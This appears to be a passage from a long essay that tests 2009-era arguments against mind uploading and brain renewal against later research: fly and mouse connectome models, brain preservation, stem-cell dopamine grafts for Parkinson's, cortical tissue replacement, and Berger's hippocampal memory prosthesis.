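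There is direct evidence that synapses hold at least some memories. Hayworth describes an experiment in which researchers gave mice a light-sensitive protein that collected only in recently enlarged synapses. A flash of light shrank those synapses, and the mice lost a skill they had just learned but kept another one. But *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists glia among the features whose importance neuroscientists understand poorly. Anyone scanning a brain carefully would have to record astrocytes, a type of glia, until somebody showed that they could be left out.

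### The fruit fly

Fruit flies provide the best test so far of what wiring can predict. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons from a female fly's connectome. In their "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, each neuron adds up its incoming signals, slowly loses the total, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties. They took the number of synapses from the connectome and used software that predicted from the images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. The team adjusted only one number, the effect per synapse.

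When researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in a computer model of a fly's brain, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired every time. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 versions. They then tested the model against living flies by using light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the flies extend their mouthparts, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

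Shiu and colleagues give the accuracy as more than 90 per cent. This figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because only 14 of the 106 types cause the movement, so answering "no" every time would be right 87 per cent of the time. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm, and nothing in Lee's argument gave reason to expect that from so crude a model.

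The model also wrongly predicted that a type of neuron called Usnea was irrelevant to feeding. The team suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, so in those cells only, they disabled a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides. This had the same effect on feeding as silencing the cells. The connectome showed which neurons Usnea connects to, but probably not the signals it sends them.

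In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, gave this model a virtual body. A promotional video showed a virtual fly following taste cues to food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and eating. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes far more modest claims. It describes how the engineers connected Shiu's brain model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and to a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensory signals to the brain model and commands to the body.

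A handful of neurons carry those commands, whereas more than a thousand descend from a real fly's brain. One pair of neuron types turns the simulated fly and another sets its speed, but separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. They describe the visual input as somewhat "decorative", since it hardly influences what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, and the engineers say the simulated fly doesn't prove that structure alone produces its behaviour.

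Bingni Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington soon showed that a simulated fly's ability to walk proves little about the brain connected to it. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated fly's body to the 302 neurons of a nematode worm, which has no legs. They wired the fly's sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically. They argue that a random network in place of the worm's neurons would have done equally well, because all the learning took place in the artificial network they trained.

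Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus made the same complaint about Eon's fly in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, and Shiu agreed that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The sphinx does not undermine Shiu's earlier results, because that work tested shuffled connections, as critics want Eon to do, and they failed.

Since then the maps have improved. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped the 166,691 neurons of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. Seven microscopes took 13 months to image less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre, and correcting the software's tracing took about 44 person-years. Even so, only 40 per cent of the detected synaptic connections have a checked neuron at both ends. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which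 marked the map's publication in September 2026, calls it the largest brain map to date. Hobbyists soon used the fly's connectome to play video games, but most trained so much extra software around it that, as Mineault says, the connectome was beside the point.

Uploading a particular person, say Maria, requires above all recovering what makes her brain different from her sister's. Nobody has yet done that, even for a fly. Flies' brains are much alike, and the models reproduce feeding and grooming, which any fly can do.

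### Mice and people

Learning shapes a mouse's cortex much more than it shapes a fly's brain, so mice are a harder test. In the MICrONS project, researchers showed films to a mouse, recorded its neurons, and then mapped the same cubic millimetre of its visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presents the combined data. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) reports that the data include about 500 million synapses and the responses of more than 70,000 excitatory neurons.

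In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) found that neurons that respond to similar features are more likely to connect with each other, even when they lie in different areas. So wiring and activity are related in the cortex as well. But a tendency across thousands of cells is not nearly enough to work out what a particular cell does from its wiring, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call the step from structure to function an unsolved problem.

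They would like to solve it in small animals first, by recording nearly every neuron in a living brain and then mapping the same brain. No one has done this yet. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system, usually too slowly to detect single spikes. In mammals, physical limits may rule out such recordings for the foreseeable future. Uploading a person would therefore depend on inferring from dead tissue how the person's neurons behaved, using rules learned in other animals.

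Scale is another problem. The report's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), puts a human brain at 30 million times the volume of a fly's. Hayworth estimated that scanning one would take 3,000 of the fastest electron microscopes ten years. The images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

But costs are falling quickly. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons quotes a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that human proofreading of a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, compared with $200 million to $300 million for the imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues say that by 2025 better software had brought the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging. They think emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. These figures give no reason to think that anyone will upload a person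 soon or that there is a permanent barrier to doing so.

### What survives in a dead brain

Andreadis wrote that "neuronal integrity deteriorates in a matter of seconds" once electrochemical activity stops. She was discussing transplants of a whole brain into another body, but the problem would be just as bad for scanning a brain.

People do lose consciousness within seconds when blood stops reaching the brain, but "seconds" is wrong for the survival of their neurons, which last much longer. In 2019 Nenad Sestan's team at Yale took the brains of pigs that a slaughterhouse had killed four hours earlier and pumped a blood substitute through them for six hours. Cells resumed using oxygen and glucose, blood vessels responded to drugs, and neurons in samples of the tissue could still fire. The brains showed no organised electrical activity, but the fluid contained drugs to suppress it. We therefore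 can't tell from this experiment whether that activity would have returned without the drugs, or whether the pigs' memories were intact.

Losing electrical activity probably doesn't erase long-term memories. For some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient and stop the circulation until the brain's electrical activity stops, and patients usually wake up knowing who they are. This also weakens Jones's objection that a map of a dead brain lacks its electrical state. Andreadis is right that delay damages the brain's fine structure, and someone who dies alone at night may lose much of it before anyone arrives.

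Preservationists try to avoid the delay. Hayworth describes aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, a method that Robert McIntyre and Greg Fahy developed. While the animal is under anaesthetic, they pump glutaraldehyde, a fixative, through its arteries for 45 minutes to lock the proteins in place. Over the next four hours they add an antifreeze until it makes up 65 per cent of the solution. They then cool the brain to −135°C, and it turns solid without forming ice. Hayworth leads the Brain Preservation Foundation, which has an interest in the method's success and in 2018 awarded it a prize for preserving a pig's brain.

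The procedure kills the animal, and no known technique could revive a brain full of fixative, so it is useful only if somebody can later read the brain's structure. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists about this and published the results in 2025. About 70 per cent agreed that connections and synaptic strengths are mainly what maintains long-term memories, but respondents did not agree on which physical details matter. The median respondent put the chance of extracting memories from a well-preserved brain at roughly 40 per cent. These are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist, but few respondents can have thought, as Andreadis did, that decay or missing detail rules it out.

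### A mind without a body

Much of the brain interprets signals from the body and the world. Without those signals, Andreadis argues, the functions that interpret them would "flail around" and the brain could go insane. She cites phantom limb pain and fibromyalgia as examples.

Fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain, is a poor example because people who have it have whole bodies. Phantom limbs fit her argument better. Many amputees still feel the missing limb, sometimes with severe pain, so a brain can hallucinate when it loses its usual signals. But they know that the limb is gone, and they remain sane. People with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, can move almost nothing but their eyes. Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir in that state by blinking one eyelid.

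Locked-in patients don't refute her either. They have lost most of the brain's output but kept most of its input. They can still see and hear, many feel touch, and their hearts, guts and hormones still affect their brains. Nobody has lived with neither input nor output, and healthy volunteers sometimes begin to hallucinate after a short time in darkness and silence. Andreadis is probably right that an emulated brain with no input at all would go badly wrong.

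Few people propose to build a brain without a body. Zanichelli and colleagues treat a body, simulated or robotic, as part of the work, and Eon's fly already has one. Connecting the brain to the body properly is harder. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* points out that most brain maps omit how the brain interacts with the rest of the body, and Eon chose settings by hand, which shows how much guesswork that leaves. A human upload would need plausible signals for hunger, balance, breathing and much else. Supplying them would take a great deal more engineering but no new principle.

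Andreadis also suggests that a mind without a body might lose its empathy and become an idiot savant or a psychotic killer. Her evidence is a short story by Paolo Bacigalupi, but we can't learn from it what would happen to a person who kept decades of human memories and had a simulated body.

Andreadis anticipates the reply that a computer could supply a whole virtual world, and says that this would put us "in god territory". But the computer would have to simulate much less than a universe, because a brain receives only what its nerves and blood carry to it. Her other answer is that somebody might unplug the computer or delete its inhabitants. That is a real danger and a good reason for an upload to care who owns the machine, but it doesn't show that uploading is impossible, because a mind must already be running on the computer before anyone can delete it.

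## Repairing the brain in place, from 2009 to 2026

In *Ghost in the Shell*, Andreadis rejects uploading and then turns to "the possible", which is leaving the brain in place and renewing it with neurons grown from embryonic stem cells. Doctors would have to put young cells in the right spot, and the cells would then have to survive, mature into the right kind of neuron and form synapses with their neighbours. She thought biologists in 2009 could barely manage any of these steps in a dish, let alone in a living person, but would eventually solve the technical problems.

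Her evidence for how hard this was is now out of date. She wrote that primary neurons, which come straight from an animal's brain, live about three weeks in a dish. That was common experience, but Steve Potter and Thomas DeMarse had already described a way to keep rat neurons alive for over a year in 2001. Brain organoids, which she praised in 2013, last longer still. In 2021 Sergiu Pașca, Daniel Geschwind and colleagues reported that they had kept organoids alive for nearly 700 days, and that the organoids' gene activity began to resemble a newborn's after about nine months. Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard has since kept some alive for more than five years. Andreadis also said that neurons cultured as precursors never fully mature. That may still be true, but they mature much further than she suggests.

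She also incorrectly calls embryonic stem cells "truly totipotent". A totipotent cell, such as a fertilised egg, can produce a whole organism and its placenta, whereas embryonic stem cells are pluripotent, meaning they can become any kind of cell in the body. *Clinical trial highlights*, a survey of cell therapies for Parkinson's disease, uses the standard term and says the cells come from an embryo four or five days after fertilisation. The mistake doesn't affect her argument, because a pluripotent cell can become a neuron. It matters more that she contrasts embryonic cells only with adult stem cells, which can turn into just a few related types. By 2007 biologists could make induced pluripotent stem cells from human skin, and surgeons have since implanted neurons grown from such cells in patients.

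### How fast a brain could be renewed

Andreadis considers the speed of replacement a larger obstacle. Renewing a large part of the brain slowly enough to preserve awareness and memory could take longer than a lifetime, and "the replacements may never catch up".

She gives no numbers, but a rough calculation can illustrate the scale. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so replacing them all over 20 years would mean replacing about 136 a second, or nearly 12 million a day. In the higher-dose group of a recent Parkinson's trial, surgeons injected 5.4 million cells into each patient. Even if every injected cell became a working neuron, a patient would need the operation about twice a day for 20 years.

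That is obviously impractical, but a single circuit would exchange only about 5 per cent of its neurons a year. Chalmers's imaginary patient loses his brain faster, at 1 per cent a month. Most neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, and replacing only the 16 billion in the cerebral cortex would take about 25 a second. Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Gundersen estimated in 1997 that the cortex loses roughly one neuron a second over adult life, so replacement at that speed would easily outpace ordinary ageing.

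Whether replacements can catch up therefore depends more on how quickly each new neuron can take over the old one's function than on how many cells doctors can supply. Nobody knows how long this would take for a neuron that helps to store a memory, or whether it is possible once the old neuron has gone.

### New neurons in the adult brain

Andreadis wrote that we are born with all the neurons we will ever have, apart from a few in the olfactory system and "possibly in the hippocampus". If adult brains already incorporate new neurons, replacing neurons seems less harmful to them.

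She is wrong about birth, because infants go on adding neurons to the cerebellum for about a year, but she is right about the adult cortex. Jonas Frisén's group at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden dated human neurons using the carbon-14 that nuclear tests released into the atmosphere in the 1950s and 1960s. A cell's DNA keeps the carbon-14 level of the year the cell formed. By this measure, a person's cortical neurons are about as old as the person.

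The hippocampus is more contentious. In 2013 Frisén's group estimated from carbon-14 that each adult hippocampus gains about 700 neurons a day. In March 2018 Shawn Sorrells, Arturo Alvarez-Buylla and colleagues looked for proteins typical of young neurons and found no such cells in adults. A month later Maura Boldrini's team at Columbia University reported thousands of young neurons in people as old as 79. The proteins break down if tissue isn't treated with a fixative soon enough, so their absence may mean only that the tissue was in poor condition. Other kinds of cell can carry some of the same proteins, so finding the proteins isn't conclusive either.

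In a 2025 study in Science, Ionut Dumitru, Marta Paterlini and others in Frisén's group looked for the dividing cells that new neurons would have to come from. They measured gene activity in individual cell nuclei from people aged up to 78, used machine learning to pick out the rare dividing cells, and located such cells in the part of the hippocampus where new neurons should form. Some adults had many and others had hardly any. This is good evidence that some people keep making neurons, but it doesn't show how many of the new cells survive or what they do for memory.

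So Andreadis's "possibly" was about right, but the exception she was sure of now looks weaker. In 2012, Frisén's group also dated neurons from the human olfactory bulb and found almost none that had formed after infancy, although mice make them throughout life. Even the 2013 estimate for the hippocampus is only 1,400 new neurons a day, counting both sides of the brain. The brain's own repairs are therefore thousands of times too slow for the renewal Andreadis wants, and they take place in a region that may be specially equipped to accept new neurons.

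### Dopamine neurons for Parkinson's disease

Andreadis observed that cell replacement had begun with diseases such as Parkinson's, and she gave a good reason for this. The movement problems result largely from the loss of one type of cell in one place, the neurons in the midbrain that make dopamine. (She also called the causes "well defined", which they aren't. In most patients nobody knows why the neurons die.)

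Surgeons in Sweden had been transplanting dopamine neurons from aborted fetuses since 1987. Early patients seemed to improve. But the transplants missed the main goals of the two trials that compared them with sham surgery, published in 2001 and 2003, and they gave some patients involuntary movements. Stem cells offered a larger and more uniform supply of neurons, and in April 2025 Nature published the first results from two trials that used them.

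In *Phase I/II trial of iPS-cell-derived dopaminergic cells for Parkinson’s disease*, Sawamoto, Doi and colleagues (2025) described seven patients aged 50 to 69 at Kyoto University Hospital. Each received young dopamine cells, grown from a donor's induced pluripotent stem cells, on both sides of the brain. The team saw no serious adverse events and no overgrowth of the grafts. Over two years, examiners rated the movement of six patients on a scale with a maximum of 132, where higher scores are worse. Four of the six improved when off their usual medication, and the average score for all six fell by 9.5 points. Brain scans also showed more dopamine production.

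Viviane Tabar and colleagues ran the other trial in the United States and Canada and reported it in *Phase I trial of hES cell-derived dopaminergic neurons for Parkinson's disease* (2025). Their product, bemdaneprocel, comes from embryonic stem cells, as Andreadis had hoped. *Parkinson's Disease Cell Transplantation Therapy*, a later review, reports that five patients received 0.9 million cells on each side of the brain and seven received 2.7 million. Three of the five patients on the lower dose improved, with a mean drop of 8.6 points. All seven on the higher dose improved, by an average of 23 points. The surgery caused seizures, which stopped with treatment, but scans at 18 months showed no tumours. The patients took anti-rejection drugs for only a year, and according to *A new dawn for Parkinson's disease*, the higher-dose group continued to improve after stopping them.

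*Human embryonic stem cell-derived dopaminergic cells for Parkinson’s disease*, published in 2026, reports a third trial, in which one of eight patients died of a lung infection. The investigators did not attribute any serious adverse event to the cells, but concluded that the main risks came from the drugs that suppress the immune system. Those drugs would be a serious problem for anyone who needed new neurons for decades, unless the neurons came from the patient's own cells.

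The results are promising, but everyone in these trials knew they had received the treatment. The earlier fetal transplants also looked promising until researchers compared them with sham surgery. Bemdaneprocel now faces the same comparison in a large phase three trial, according to *The translational journey of human pluripotent stem cells*.

Japan approved the Kyoto treatment, under the name Amchepry, without waiting for such a trial. Jackon (2026) reported in *Japan grants conditional, limited approval to a stem cell-based therapy for Parkinson’s* that the approval covered certain patients within the Japanese health system. Surgeons in Kyoto treated the first of them, a woman in her fifties, in early October 2026. She was back at work by the end of the month, according to News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital*. Her return to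 work is a good sign for her recovery from surgery, but it doesn't show whether the treatment works, because grafted cells take many months to mature.

Of Andreadis's four steps, these teams have probably achieved delivery, survival and maturation, since the scans detect cells that make dopamine long after the operation. The scans can't show whether those cells have formed synapses. The surgeons also don't restore the original circuit. The dead neurons were in the substantia nigra, in the midbrain, and sent long fibres up to the putamen, where they released dopamine. Surgeons inject the new cells straight into the putamen so that their fibres don't have to grow there from the midbrain.

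If this shortcut works, it's because a dopamine neuron's main job is to supply a chemical to a broad area. Maria could probably have all her dopamine neurons replaced without forgetting her sister's name. A cortical neuron may matter because of the particular cells it connects to, and for those neurons Andreadis wanted doctors to recreate the existing connections, which no Parkinson's trial has tried to do.

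### Replacing the cortex

Jean Hébert, a neuroscientist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, wants to replace cortical tissue. In *Could an old brain be made young again?*, Hébert (2022) describes brain ageing as random damage to nearly everything, including DNA, fats, the myelin that insulates nerve fibres, and the matrix of molecules around the cells. If he is right, adding young neurons would not be enough, because the tissue around them would still be old. He would instead remove small pieces of old cortex, one after another, and fill the gaps with young tissue containing all the necessary kinds of cell.

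In 2023 his laboratory tested a simple version in mice. The researchers sucked out part of an adult mouse's cortex and filled the hole with loose cells from the brains of mouse embryos. Within a week, blood vessels had grown throughout the grafts. Within a month, the new neurons were active, and some responded when the mouse saw something. The new neurons also sent fibres to appropriate parts of the brain. That same year, Isaac Chen's team at the University of Pennsylvania reported that human organoids implanted in the injured visual cortex of adult rats could respond to light.

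In 2024 the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds risky medical research, hired Hébert as a programme manager. MIT Technology Review reported that he had proposed a $110 million project to test his ideas in monkeys and other animals, and had said that officials "didn't blink" at the price. The agency's programme, Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue, is for people who have lost cortex to stroke, injury or disease. This aim is more modest than rejuvenating healthy people and much easier to test, because a patient who regains the use of a hand has plainly benefited.

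Replacing a person's cortex this way might destroy her memories. Andreadis warned that removing a large part of a brain structure causes permanent deficits except in very early infancy. Hébert hopes to avoid this by replacing the tissue slowly. When a tumour grows slowly through an area that controls speech, other areas sometimes take over, and the patient keeps talking. He infers that new tissue could likewise gradually take over what the old cortex stores.

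The inference is reasonable for speech, which people practise all day, but weaker for a memory that Maria hasn't recalled in 30 years. Her brain would have no obvious occasion to copy it before a surgeon removed the tissue. Researchers could test this by teaching animals something that depends on a known patch of cortex, replacing the patch bit by bit without letting them rehearse, and then checking whether they remember. Until someone does, Hébert has evidence that new cortex can work, but not that it can take over memories from the tissue it replaces.

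### The memory chip

Andreadis contrasted this kind of repair with Theodore Berger's memory chip. She thought Berger treated the brain as a black box, whereas anyone renewing the hippocampus or cortex of a person with Alzheimer's disease would need "to know exactly what and where to repair". Berger had already heard a similar objection from other neuroscientists. "They tell me I don't know what memory is, which is true," he told Popular Science, but his answer was, in effect, to go ahead and replace it without understanding it.

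His device works on two neighbouring groups of cells in the hippocampus, called CA3 and CA1. When someone forms a memory, signals pass from CA3 to CA1. Electrodes record the spikes in CA3, and a mathematical model uses them to predict when the cells in CA1 should fire. For each CA1 cell, the model adds up the effects of the incoming spikes, the after-effect of the cell's own last spike and random noise, and it predicts a new spike if the total crosses a threshold. The device then stimulates CA1 with tiny pulses in the predicted pattern. The researchers don't need to know what the pattern means, because they fit the model to recordings from times when the subject remembered correctly and try to reproduce that activity later.

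*Memory Prosthesis* describes an experiment in which researchers used a chemical to damage the connection between CA3 and CA1 in rats that had learned a memory task. The rats then chose correctly less than half the time without the device and more than 90 per cent of the time with it.

The first human results came in 2018. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. There were eight patients, according to Wake Forest Baptist's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018). They saw an image and had to pick it out from several others after a short delay. Stimulation with their own patterns improved their performance by 37 per cent over baseline. In a second test, they had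 to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and improved by 35 per cent.

Later results are less clear. Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, compared the correct pattern with no stimulation and with a wrong pattern, which was either random or meant for a different sort of image. Patients with no history of head injury recognised 71 per cent of images without stimulation, 81 per cent with the correct pattern and 72 per cent with a wrong one. So the benefit depends on the pattern, not just on current reaching the hippocampus. But the team concluded that patients with head injuries benefited more, which their combined figures hardly support. The relative gain was 14.8 per cent in patients without such injuries, 15.8 per cent in those with milder or repeated ones and 14.1 per cent in those with serious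 ones. The team also left out pictures of buildings, because one version of the stimulation had consistently worsened memory for them.

That version used a fixed pattern for each category of image. Two years later, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) examined it more fully in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, testing patterns for animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles in 14 patients. Memory changed significantly in 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, the ratio was more than four to one. The team admitted that the codes they had derived were not very accurate.

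Berger had predicted in 2007 that human trials of a device able to replace damaged memory cells were less than 15 years away. Human tests began within that time, but the device assisted the patients' existing hippocampus, and Robert Hampson described it as a boost to memory, not a replacement. The patients had the electrodes only briefly. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, caution that nobody has yet established how well the original result applies to larger groups or other tasks.

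Even so, Berger has partly answered Andreadis. He and his colleagues needed to know where to put the electrodes, and they relied on decades of research into the anatomy of the hippocampus, but they improved people's memory without a theory of how the mind works. The same is true of her own favourite example of repair, transplanting dopamine neurons. Surgeons don't choose which synapses the cells will form, and they don't need to know what the patient is thinking.

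Her objection has more force when the aim is to restore particular memories. The category patterns, which were meant to act on specific content, sometimes made memory worse. Song (2026), in *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface*, points out that the original model copies the signals passing from CA3 to CA1 without decoding what the person is remembering. Song, who helped build the model, considers it an open question whether writing a pattern into the hippocampus could make someone relive an event. The device also has to learn from recordings of correct answers, and a person with advanced Alzheimer's may no longer produce any.
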